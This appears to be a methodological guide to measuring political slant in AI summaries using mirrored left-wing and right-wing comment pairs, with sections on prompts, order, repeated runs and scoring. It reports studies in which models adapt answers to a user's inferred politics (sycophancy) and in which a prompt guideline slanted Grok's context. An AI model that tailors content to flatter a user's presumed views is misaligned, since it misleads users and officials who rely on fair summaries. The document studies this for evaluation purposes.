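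A difference in register, or level of formality, is harder to measure. One commenter might "respectfully urge the agency to adopt the rule" while the opposing commenter calls it "a joke". To check, the experimenter can blank out the words that reveal each position and ask readers which side wrote the text. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the style reveals the side.

Mirrored statements should be equally explicit. "I wonder whether anyone in Washington has ever met a payroll" leaves a little more doubt about the commenter's position than "I oppose the rule." A summary that says the first commenter "appears to oppose" the rule is accurate, and an experimenter who scores it as hedging will find a slant that isn't there. To check for this, readers can state each commenter's position and how sure they are of it. Their confidence should be about the same for both twins.

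Twins can also differ in how extreme they are. The natural opposite of a call for a $15 minimum wage is a call to keep the current one, and a call to abolish all minimum wages is much more extreme. Kreutner and colleagues warn that a model asked to oppose a speech in favor of banning products of forced labor may defend forced labor as economically responsible. A real opponent would be more likely to object to the cost of inspecting suppliers. To check for this, an experimenter could adapt a scale from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which rates texts from 1 to 5 between a strongly left-wing example and a strongly right-wing one, with 3 as the balanced midpoint. A left-wing text rated 2 would match a right-wing twin rated 4, so a twin rated 5 would need to be made milder.

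Mirrored statements may differ in emotional tone, for instance when one diner owner writes that low wages "cost me two workers" and the other that high wages "gutted my business". Human raters can score the anger or distress in each statement. Automatic sentiment scores are less suitable because a program may treat the word "oppose" as negative in itself.

Twins should also give the same number and kind of reasons. In one TwinViews pair, the left-leaning statement makes one claim, that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens. The right-leaning statement makes two, that marriage is only for a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The experimenter can catch such mismatches by listing each twin's claims, examples and figures separately and comparing the lists.

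Lastly, one twin may be more familiar to the model from its training. "Health care is a human right" is a much more common slogan than "health care is not a human right", so the model has probably seen many more paraphrases of it. Edited comments carry a similar risk, since only the original could be in the training data. The experimenter can give the model the first half of each twin and see whether it completes it word for word. Choosing recent events also helps. Kreutner and colleagues used Llama 3 because its training data reportedly ended before the first of their votes in January 2024, though they note that the data could still include votes on similar proposals.

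### When one twin makes a false claim

Reversing a true factual claim usually produces a false one, and swapping politicians' names can do the same. Suppose a left-wing commenter writes that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and a right-wing commenter in the mirrored version writes that it doesn't. If the model adds that scientists disagree with the second claim, it has hedged only the right-wing comment, but with good reason, because that claim is false.

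Whether the hedge belongs in the summary depends on the summary's purpose. An official who wants to know what people said needs only "the commenter argues that fossil fuels do not warm the planet", which reports the claim without endorsing it. An official who has no time to check the claims may want the correction too. Either approach can be fair to both sides, as long as the summarizer also applies it to false claims from the left.

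Experimenters can avoid the problem by testing only value claims, such as "the government should guarantee a living wage" and "the government should leave wages to employers and workers". No record or measurement could show that either claim is false, so hedging only one of them in a summary would have no factual basis. Experimenters also don't have to decide who is right about contested facts.

The objection to testing only value statements is that real comments mix values and facts. People who write to an agency usually say what they want and then explain what they think the rule will do. The second part is most useful to the agency, because it needs evidence about the rule's effects. A test limited to values would not detect a summarizer that reports "wages should be left to employers" perfectly but adds "claims" and "might" to every right-wing account of lost jobs.

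Mirrored statements can include facts without making one side wrong. Both twins can describe personal experiences that nobody can check, as the diner owners do, or both can use true claims. If officials forecast that a wage increase would cut some jobs and lift some families out of poverty, the opponent can cite the jobs figure and the supporter the poverty figure.

A more demanding test adds a false version of each side's comment, in which the figure is ten times the official one. If the summarizer flags the opponent's inflated figure but repeats the supporter's, a general preference for accuracy can't explain the difference. But the two errors have to be equally easy to spot, or the summarizer may flag one more often because it is more obvious.

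Someone must also decide which claims are false, and using a language model for this is risky. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false answers. The datasets covered subjects such as science and basic facts, and the researchers removed the few political examples they found before training. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements in TwinViews. Many of those statements are about what the government should do and are neither true nor false.

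The researchers checked whether style could explain the lean, such as negative words appearing more often in both false answers and right-leaning statements. A simple program that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean for one dataset but not for the other three, so the cause remains unclear. The study suggests that training a model to prefer true statements can also make it prefer left-leaning ones. However, the researchers used fairly small models to score short statements, and the results don't show that a current model would misjudge a specific fact.

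Judging claims by their sources could introduce a similar lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models tended to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. It is better to have people from both political sides check each claim against original records, and to drop the claims they can't agree on. This loses some of the most contested subjects, but a result that depends on a disputed fact would convince few people.

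The main test should probably use value claims and personal experiences, with public facts in a separate set. If the summarizer treats the sides alike in the main test but not in the factual set, the experimenter will know to check how it handles facts before calling the difference political.

### The checks applied to one pair

The two diner owners' comments on the $15 minimum wage look well matched, but they don't pass every check.

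| Check | Result for the diner pair |
|---|---|
| Position | Passes: one owner supports the proposal and the other opposes it |
| Length | Passes: 30 words each |
| Register and grammar | Passes: the sentences have the same structure and similar vocabulary |
| Explicitness | Passes: both owners state their position in the first sentence |
| Extremity | Passes: both respond to the same $15 figure |
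| Emotional tone | Passes: both describe their losses plainly |
| Reasons | Passes: each gives one experience and one sum of money |
| Factual accuracy | Fails: the opponent's account is harder to believe |
| Familiarity | Doubtful: business owners may be better known for opposing wage increases |

The failure comes from the opponent's second sentence, "Higher wages cost me two workers last year". The $15 wage is still only a proposal, so it is unclear which higher wages the owner means. It is also unclear why better pay would make workers leave, while low pay is an obvious reason to leave. If a summarizer wrote "claiming" only for the opponent, the cause might be this unclear sentence.

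Replacing the second sentence of each comment removes the problem. The supporter now writes, "Last year my pay was too low to keep two workers, and each departure cost me $3,000 in training." The opponent writes, "Last year my payroll was too high to keep two workers, and each departure cost me $3,000 in sales." Each full comment is now 33 words long, the two differ in only four words, and neither relies on a wage increase that hasn't happened. The experimenter can address the doubt about familiarity by adding a second pair in which both speakers are waiters.

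## Running the summarizer: order, prompts and repeated runs

Even well-matched statements can give a misleading result if the experimenter runs them badly. For instance, if the left-wing comments always come first, a summarizer that favors early material will seem to lean left. The experimenter therefore has to run both mirrored versions under the same conditions, and should deliberately vary some of those conditions across runs.

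| Setting | In the main test | As a further test |
|---|---|---|
| Statement order | Each twin takes each position equally often | None needed |
| Speaker labels | Neutral labels such as "Comment 1" | Names or parties |
| Summary length | One word limit for both twins | A tighter limit, which forces more omissions |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) | Identical for both twins | Remove one instruction at a time |
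| Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) | The value that the real tool uses | Near zero |
| Model version | One exact, dated version | Each new version |
| Number of runs | About five per input | More if the scores vary widely |

Kim and colleagues found that labeling a comment with a name and an occupation can change its summary, even when the comment itself is unchanged. Neutral labels should be numbered by the comments' current positions, because a comment still labeled "Comment 1" in seventh place reveals the original order.

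The word limit should be a maximum, not an exact length. One diner owner got 25 words and the other 15, and requiring exactly 20 words per summary would have hidden this difference in emphasis. A technical cap on output is riskier because it can cut a summary off mid-sentence, removing text about whichever side came last.

### Why order matters

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) arranged 120 news articles about abortion in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, so every article appeared twice in each position. Ma then compared each summary with each article using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning even when the wording differs.

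Articles scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when placed first than when placed second or third, even though the prompt asked for an overview that "fairly represents all sides". Scores for the second and third positions did not differ detectably. The effect was modest, since position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and 4% for opposing ones. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect of position.

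Huang and colleagues found that article order had little effect on news summaries. Putting the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first typically changed ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, by less than 0.02. But an overall score like this can stay the same when a summary gains a left-wing detail and loses a right-wing one. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) examined which documents the models drew on. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were least affected by a document's position in the input, but still favored some positions more than human summarizers did. Models also took more from longer documents, though length seemed to matter less than position.

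Newer models may handle order better, but balancing it costs little, so there is no good reason to rely on that.

### A counterbalancing scheme

For a joint summary of one supporter's comment and one opponent's, two orders are enough, one with each comment first. Larger sets need more orders. The scheme below is for four comments. Each comment takes each position once and directly follows every other comment once, so no comment always has the same neighbor.

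| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The experimenter runs the summarizer on the original corpus in each of these four orders, then replaces every comment with its twin and repeats the process. Across the eight inputs, both versions of each comment appear once in every position. Running each input five times produces 40 summaries.

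Mirroring removes some order effects even when the comments are run in only one order. If comment A comes first in both corpora, the left has first place in one and the right has it in the other, so any fixed advantage for first place cancels out of the slant. Position can still distort the majority effect. Suppose that seven supporters precede three opponents. In the mirrored corpus, seven opponents precede three supporters, so the majority comes first both times, and any advantage from coming early is counted as an effect of the majority's size.

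The cancellation also fails if going first helps one side more than the other. In Ma's data, going first gave supportive articles an advantage of 0.028 to 0.038 and opposing articles an advantage of 0.021 to 0.024, though that difference could be due to chance.

A docket of 1,000 comments would need 1,000 orders under the full scheme. A shorter version is to shuffle the comments, cut the list into ten equal blocks, and move the last block to the front for each new order. After ten orders, every comment has been in every tenth of the input. Reversing the list would not be enough, because a comment in the middle would stay there.

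The instructions can also list the stances in a particular order. Ma's prompt always listed them as "pro, neutral, and con", whichever article came first. An experimenter who asks for "the arguments for and against" should ask for "the arguments against and for" in half of the runs.

### How one guideline created a slant

An audit of Grok provides the clearest evidence that prompt wording can create a political slant. On X, users can click an "Explain this post" button to have Grok add context to a post. X has published the button's prompt, which includes four guidelines for a good response. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used this prompt to test whether Grok treats pro-choice and pro-life posts alike.

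The experiment used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, with no more than one per account, and ran each post through the summarizer five times. Every response contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it.

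Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this pattern in two ways. Below, P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) is the probability that a claim is pro-life when the post is pro-life.

Support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

Support bias compares how often Grok backs each side's posts, and opposition bias compares how often it contradicts them. Both are zero if Grok treats the sides alike and positive if it favors the pro-life side. The estimates were 0.24 for support bias (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and 0.04 for opposition bias (0.01 to 0.08).

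To find the cause, the researchers removed each guideline in turn and ran the posts again. The guideline that stood out was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about an opinion.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

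The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favor a party, and it includes an instruction to be objective. A plausible explanation is that Grok associates the "mainstream" view of abortion with the pro-choice side, so a request to challenge the mainstream helps the pro-life side. On a subject where the mainstream view seems conservative, the same line might help the left, but the audit covered only abortion.

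The posts were not mirrored pairs, so some of the original 0.24 could come from differences between the pro-life and pro-choice posts. The evidence for the guideline's effect is stronger, because the researchers compared responses to the same posts with and without it. It is less certain that this effect applies to summaries, because Grok was adding context, which gives a model far more freedom to choose what to include than summarizing does. The posts also dated from 2016, and a single model did the classification.

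This method is easy to apply to mirrored pairs. An experimenter can run the same pairs with the full prompt, then again with the instructions removed one at a time. Summarizer instructions such as "flag unsupported claims" and "focus on substantive comments" are plausible sources of slant, since a model could apply either one more strictly to one side. Even instructions without a partisan effect can alter what the experimenter measures. In the Grok audit, a guideline to include only relevant context produced more neutral claims, while a guideline to provide scientific evidence produced fewer.

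### Prompts that improve measured fairness

Changing the prompt can also help. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had models count the statements on each side, then write a summary that reflected the counts. They drew on psychological research in which people reason better about counts such as "4 out of 8" than about abstract probabilities.

Their political test used 900 collections of 30 tweets from a dataset by Dash and colleagues. A third of the collections were evenly split, a third 75% Republican and a third 75% Democratic. Five models summarized them with several prompts, including a plain request, the same request with "be fair with your output" added, and one with "Let's think step by step". The researchers then tried each kind of prompt with and without the counting instruction.

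One measure, SPD, is how much the political mix of a summary's sentences differs from that of its input, so a lower score is better. Among the step-by-step prompts, counting improved SPD most for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With counting added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 37.8 |

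Llama 70B's score improved by 14%, while the two weakest models did slightly worse. In a published example about product reviews, Llama 8B skipped the counting. Just telling the models to be fair changed their scores very little, and sometimes made them worse.

A second score, SOF, measures how unevenly a summary under-represents the two sides. With step-by-step prompts, counting improved SOF by about 2% to 7% for lopsided collections but worsened it for balanced ones, where scores were already close to zero. Counting combined with "be fair with your output" also improved SOF for lopsided collections, by about 1% to 5%, but adding counting to the plain request did not.

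Even with these gains, most of the unfair summaries remained unfair. By another measure, about 67% of the tweet summaries were unfair when the model didn't count first, and counting changed that figure by about two percentage points at most. Two thirds of the collections were lopsided, so nearly every summary of a lopsided collection probably failed the test whether or not the model counted first.

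It is also unclear whether the counting prompt reduced slant at all. The researchers reported the size of the unfairness but not its direction, so a better score could mean less partisan lean or a smaller distortion of the majority's share. Running the prompt on a mirrored corpus would show which of these happened. Giving each side space in proportion to its numbers, as the prompt requires, is also a poor standard for an agency that tells commenters the process is not a vote.

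### Who the model thinks is asking

A prompt can also influence a model by revealing who the user is. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to want. The researchers collected 30,990 answers to political questionnaires from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the questions the same and varied only the description of the person asking.

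Researchers took 500 questions on which Americans divide sharply by party and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans in past surveys. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker was introduced as "a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% for "a progressive Democrat". On the researchers' main measure of distance, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

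When the asker gave no introduction, the models seem to have assumed a left-leaning one. In a follow-up with 30 questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time with no introduction, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. However, a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably explains some of the shift.

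Leaving out the user's identity doesn't make a summarization prompt neutral. A request to summarize comments "for our research on political bias" gives the model a clue about the user, as does a system prompt that names a senator's office. A comment can also be a clue if the model mistakes its author for the user, so the prompt should state that a member of the public wrote it.

The effect may differ in size for summaries, because the questionnaires were about the model's own view, while a summarizer works from a text that limits what it can properly write. Törnberg and Schimmel did not test whether a conservative user gets a fuller summary of a right-wing comment than a progressive user does. An experimenter could do so by running every mirrored pair with no stated user, a progressive user, a conservative user and an agency employee with no stated politics. If the slant changes with the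 user, the experimenter should report all four results, because their average might not match the slant in any of them.

### Temperature and the number of runs

At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely next word almost every time, so repeated runs give nearly identical summaries and ten runs are little better than one. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 for REFER to make their results easier to reproduce. But the experimenter then sees only one of the many summaries that a tool with a higher temperature might give its users.

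Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether randomness could explain their findings by repeating the main part of the experiment three times at a temperature of 1 and once at zero. Most answers did not change between repeats, and the asymmetry between the two partisan askers was about the same at both temperatures. But each answer was a single letter, and a 100-word summary can vary in many more ways, so a summarizer test should include repeated runs from the start.

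How many runs to do depends on how much the results vary from pair to pair and from run to run. The standard error shows how far chance typically moves the average gap away from its true value:

Standard error = √[(a² + b²/R) / P]

Here P is the number of pairs, R is the number of runs per twin, a is the standard deviation of the true gap between pairs, and b is the standard deviation of one pair's gap between runs. If a and b are both 10 percentage points, the results are as follows:

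| Pairs | Runs per twin | Total summaries | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.63 |

Going from five runs to twenty barely helps, because extra runs can't make up for having too few pairs. A set of 1,000 summaries gives a much more precise answer if it comes from 500 pairs rather than 100. But adding pairs takes work, since people have to check each one, while an extra run takes very little. About five runs of as many pairs as the experimenter can properly check is a reasonable compromise, with enough repeats to estimate the noise floor.

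Repeated runs are not independent evidence. The 1,170 claims in the Grok audit came from only 78 posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for this. Treating each claim as an independent observation would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Testing a bare model or a deployed product

An experimenter can test a bare model through its developer's programming interface (API), with full control over the prompt. A deployed product adds its own hidden instructions and perhaps a web search, a filter or a memory of earlier conversations. All of these are part of the summarizer, so finding no slant in the bare model does not show that the product has none.

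The Grok audit was between the two. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature through the API, with the published prompt and web search on, instead of pressing the button on X. This let them remove guidelines from the prompt, which they couldn't have done on the live site. However, the live feature may differ from the rebuilt one in ways that aren't visible in the prompt. Most outside researchers can't get this close, because companies often keep their prompts secret.

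An agency that wants to know whether its own tool is slanted should test the tool as its staff use it. If the test shows a slant, running the same pairs through the underlying model with a plain prompt can help locate the cause. If the slant then disappears, it probably comes from something the product adds; otherwise it probably comes from the model.

Products also change without notice. LinkedIn withdrew its AI tool for improving posts shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper, which included another experiment inspired by that tool. With an API, the experimenter can often request a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". With a product, it is safer to run the twins back to back, each in a new conversation, and to randomize which goes first. An update halfway through the experiment will then affect both sides about equally. If all the left-wing comments ran on Monday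 and all the right-wing ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like slant.

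## Scoring the summaries and computing the slant

The experimenter has to score each summary numerically to compare the left-wing and right-wing twins. Fidelity, hedging and emphasis need separate scores, because a summary can report every point in a comment and still cast doubt on all of them.

The corrected diner comments can serve as an example. Both owners lost two workers last year, which the supporter blames on low pay and the opponent on a high payroll. Suppose a model summarizes the two comments together:

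> A diner owner with nine employees supports the $15 minimum wage because the business lost two workers to low pay last year, at $3,000 each in training. Another diner owner opposes it, claiming that high payroll costs might have led to staff losses.

### Fidelity

The fidelity score is the share of a comment's claims that the summary entails. A summary entails a claim if anyone who accepted the summary would also have to accept the claim. The scorer lists each comment's claims before reading the summary, then checks them one at a time.

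| Claim in the comment | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a diner | Kept | Kept |
| Has nine employees | Kept | Missing |
| Supports or opposes the $15 wage | Kept | Kept |
| Lost two workers last year | Kept | Missing |
| Blames pay or payroll for the loss | Kept | Kept, with hedges |
| Each departure cost $3,000 | Kept | Missing |

The supporter scores 6 out of 6, or 1.00, and the opponent scores 3 out of 6, or 0.50. "Staff losses" doesn't count as reporting the two lost workers, because a reader couldn't tell the number or the year from it.

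The scorer should read each claim as "the commenter says that...", since a summary can report an opinion without endorsing it. The scorer should also ignore added hedges when scoring fidelity. Otherwise "might have led to" would count against the opponent twice, under both fidelity and hedging.

Counting all claims equally is crude, because an agency needs to know the commenter's position more than the number of employees. An experimenter can mark the most important claims in advance and report a second score for only those claims, as long as both twins have the same number of them.

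The share of claims kept is a poor guide to stance flips. A summary that wrongly said the opponent supports the wage, but got everything else about her right, would still keep five of the six claims and score 0.83. The experimenter should therefore report the stance-flip rate separately, as the share of summaries that contain a flip. In the example, neither owner's position flips. Flips are probably rare, so a small test can't estimate their rate precisely. Even if 300 independent summaries contain no flips, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

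### Hedging

The hedging score is the number of hedges the summary adds, divided by the number of claims it reports. The example adds two hedges, "claiming" and "might", to the opponent's three reported claims, for a score of 0.67. It adds none to the supporter's six, for a score of zero. Dividing matters because a summary that reports more claims has more places to put a hedge.

Hedges include words that express doubt, such as "perhaps" and "allegedly", and distancing verbs, such as "claims" and "insists", which hint that the speaker may be wrong. "Says" and "writes" are neutral. "Notes" and "points out" suggest that a claim is true, so the experimenter should count them separately. If the supporter "points out" a cost and the opponent "says" there is one, the summary favors the supporter even though it hedges neither claim.

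A program can find many hedges with a word list. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) uses a list of ten expressions, including "maybe", "could", "I think" and "arguably", to measure hedging in comments from the public. In summaries, a list like this would miss "claiming" and wrongly count "could" in "I could not find workers". Somebody also has to compare each match with the original comment to check whether the summarizer added the hedge or the commenter wrote it.

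The gap between the sides can be zero even when the summaries of both hedge too much. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* scores helpfulness separately from balance because a model that loads every answer to political prompts with caveats looks balanced. In the same way, a summarizer that adds "allegedly" to every claim from both sides has no slant in its hedging, but its summaries are bad. The experimenter should report each side's average score as well as the gap.

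A summarizer can also get a low hedging score by omitting the opponent's most disputed claims, since it can't hedge claims it leaves out. A low score is therefore reassuring only if fidelity is high. If a summary reports none of a comment's claims, the hedging score is undefined, and the experimenter should report how often this happens on each side.

### Emphasis

Emphasis has three measures: each side's share of the words, which side comes first, and how many of each side's reasons the summary keeps. In the example, the supporter gets 26 of the 42 words, or 62%, and comes first. Each owner gave one reason, about how wages affect staffing, and the summary keeps both. So the summary favors the supporter on two of the three measures.

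Word share should usually be the main score because it can detect small differences. It should exclude words that cast doubt on a claim, since "contrary to most research" would add four words to the opponent's share without conveying any more of her view. First position is informative only over many summaries. If each side comes first in half of the inputs, it should also come first in about half of the summaries. The count of reasons is most useful for longer comments, where a summary might keep three of the supporter's four reasons and only one of the opponent's.

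When the summarizer handles each comment separately, the two sides don't appear in the same summary, so Kim and colleagues instead divided each summary's word count by that of the original comment. They treat this ratio as ambiguous, since a longer summary may be more complete or just padded.

### Why embedding similarity can miss a reversed stance

Checking claims takes time, so researchers often use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction.

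Cosine similarity can miss a reversed stance because texts on opposite sides of an issue share most of their content. In a simplified embedding with two numbers, one for topic and one for stance, the opponent's comment might be (0.98, −0.20). A summary that reversed her stance would be (0.98, 0.20). Their cosine similarity is about 0.92, because the large topic numbers match and the stance numbers are too small to matter much. An accurate but vague summary about "business costs" could easily score lower. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but a difference in stance can likewise have little effect on the score.

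Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity as their main measure of fidelity, but they acknowledge that it shows whether a summary discusses the same content as the comment, not whether it is logically faithful to the comment's claims. Mahajan describes the opposite error, where an acceptable summary gets a mediocre score. If a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity is only moderate, though the summary arguably only generalizes the point.

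Mirrored pairs make it easy to check an embedding model. The experimenter takes accurate summaries of the right-wing comments and measures how similar each one is to its source comment and to that comment's left-wing twin. If the two similarities are about the same, the measure can't detect a stance flip. It may still be useful for finding summaries that omit a lot, which someone can then read.

### Comparing official summaries with random comments

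A similarity score of 0.51 is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Mahajan addresses this with a framework called participatory provenance, which measures how much of each person's submission survives in a summary of a public consultation.

The test case was Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on its national AI strategy, which drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The government used several language models to sort the responses, with human review at multiple stages, and drew on the results to write its official report. Mahajan studied the report's six-sentence summaries of two topics. Mahajan reports a total of 5,253 respondents, but that double-counts the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, so the actual number is 2,861.

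Each participant's coverage score is the cosine similarity between their response and the closest of the six summary sentences. To create a baseline, Mahajan picked six participants at random, treated their responses as if they were the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Mahajan repeated this 2,000 times to find how well six random responses typically cover the rest. Mahajan reasoned that an official summary should do better, because its writers can choose what to include.

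| Topic | Responses | Coverage by official summary | Coverage by random responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 2,496 | 0.514 | 0.565 | −9.1% |
| Safe AI and public trust | 2,757 | 0.533 | 0.579 | −8.0% |

Both official summaries did worse than the baseline, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the average random draw. If the draws were normally distributed, about 2% of them would score that low, but the reported probability is below 0.1%. The comparison also favors the random responses because they are in the same informal style as the other participants' responses, and each can combine answers to as many as three questions. A sentence in official prose may score lower for its style or brevity even if it represents people's views just as well.

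Mahajan classified participants as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, which applied to 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. About 16% of any normal distribution falls below that line, so we can learn almost nothing about the quality of the summaries from these percentages.

Mahajan used a program to group similar responses, then compared how many in each group fell below the line and were counted as excluded. The rate was 79% among critics of educational technology, 88% among people who distrusted technology and its oversight, and zero in the group that wrote about workforce skills. Mahajan concludes that the summaries underrepresent dissent, but only 0.7% of a group skeptical of AI in education were excluded, compared with 50% of a group that wanted trust through transparency and regulation. Shorter responses also had lower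 coverage, even after adjustment for other features of the writing.

The study reports one "directional flip", in which a summary sentence endorses a position that the participants closest to it opposed. According to the sentence, people emphasized critical thinking and ethics "over narrow technical training". The participants wanted those subjects to replace AI-focused training, not supplement it. The summary seems to soften their view more than reverse it, so an experiment needs a strict definition of a stance flip.

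Participatory provenance does not measure partisan slant. The participants had no left or right labels, and people helped to produce the summaries, so a model may not be responsible for the gaps in coverage. But the random baseline could help in experiments that use a balanced corpus. Suppose a summary's coverage is 0.60 for left-wing comments and 0.52 for right-wing ones, while a random selection with equal numbers of comments from each side scores 0.61 and 0.53. The summarizer hasn't widened the 0.08 gap, which probably exists because left-wing comments are more alike and therefore easier to cover.

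### From scores to an estimate of slant

In a mirrored experiment, each twin provides the comparison for the other. For pair *i*, the gap is the left-wing twin's score minus the right-wing twin's score, and the estimate of slant is the average gap over all P pairs:

Dᵢ = Lᵢ − Rᵢ

Mean D = (D₁ + D₂ + ... + D_P) / P

The diner pair has a fidelity gap of 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The hedging gap is −0.67, but more hedging is a disadvantage, so it is clearer to reverse the sign and report 0.67. A positive gap then always means an advantage for the left. The word-share gap is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, twice what the earlier slant formula for a mirrored corpus would give, because that formula measures how far the left's share is from one half instead of its lead over the right.

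Pairing makes the estimate more precise. Some issues are harder to summarize than others, but both twins share that difficulty, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of its effect. If the twins' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when comparing two models on the same questions.

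Suppose an experiment with 40 pairs finds a mean fidelity gap of 0.06, so that summaries keep six percentage points more of the left-wing claims. The gaps vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.20. If each pair is on a different issue, the calculation is:

Standard error = 0.20 / √40 = 0.032

95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.032 = about −0.002 to 0.122

The interval just includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with both no slant and a gap of 12 percentage points.

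The interval would be wider if several pairs were on the same issue. Four pairs about the minimum wage might all favor the left because of how the model handles that subject, so together they provide less information than four pairs on separate issues. Clustered standard errors account for this:

Clustered standard error = (1/P) × √[sum over issues of (sum of Dᵢ − mean D within the issue)²]

Unrelated gaps within an issue tend to cancel out, but gaps that mostly lie on the same side of the average add up before the squaring and increase the standard error. If the 40 pairs included four on each of ten issues, and gaps on the same issue had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.044 and the 95% interval would run from about −0.025 to 0.145. The correction can be much larger. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error in one reading-comprehension test with many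 questions about each passage. With only ten issues, the clustered standard error is itself imprecise, so it is better to cover many issues with a few pairs each.

The experimenter should also report the gap for each issue. A summarizer that favors the left by ten points on climate and the right by ten points on taxes could have an average gap of zero.

### How many pairs and runs

The experiment with 40 pairs was too small. Even if the true gap were exactly 0.06, an experiment of that size would find a significant result slightly less than half the time. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, which works for mirrored pairs too:

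P = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a² + b²/R) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. As in the earlier standard-error formula, a is the spread between pairs, b is the spread between runs, and R is the number of runs per twin. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a gap of 0.03, and the overall spread is 0.20, with 0.12 coming from differences between pairs and 0.16 from run-to-run noise. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the overall spread (0.12² + 0.16² = 0.20²).

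| Runs per twin | Pairs needed | Total summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 698 |
| 5 | 171 | 1,710 |
| 20 | 137 | 5,480 |
| Unlimited | 126 | Unlimited |

Five runs cut the number of pairs needed by about half. Fifteen more runs reduce it by only another 34, and no number of runs brings it below 126. Halving δ would quadruple the number of pairs needed. These figures assume independent pairs, so an experiment with several pairs per issue needs more pairs.

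Repeated runs help more when noise between runs is larger than noise between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this was usually the case. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated runs reduced that to 2 to 4 points. Summaries may behave differently, because these scores came from tasks such as mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong. A pilot with about 20 pairs and five runs of each can provide rough values for a and b.

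### Measuring the noise floor

In the same pilot, Kim and colleagues measured the noise in the scores by running 20 comments five times each. They calculated how much of the variation in each score came from differences between comments rather than between runs. This share was 0.88 for semantic similarity and 0.83 for length. For sentiment it was 0.695, just below the minimum of 0.70 they had set in advance, so they interpreted the sentiment results cautiously. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, and scores would probably vary more between runs at a higher temperature.

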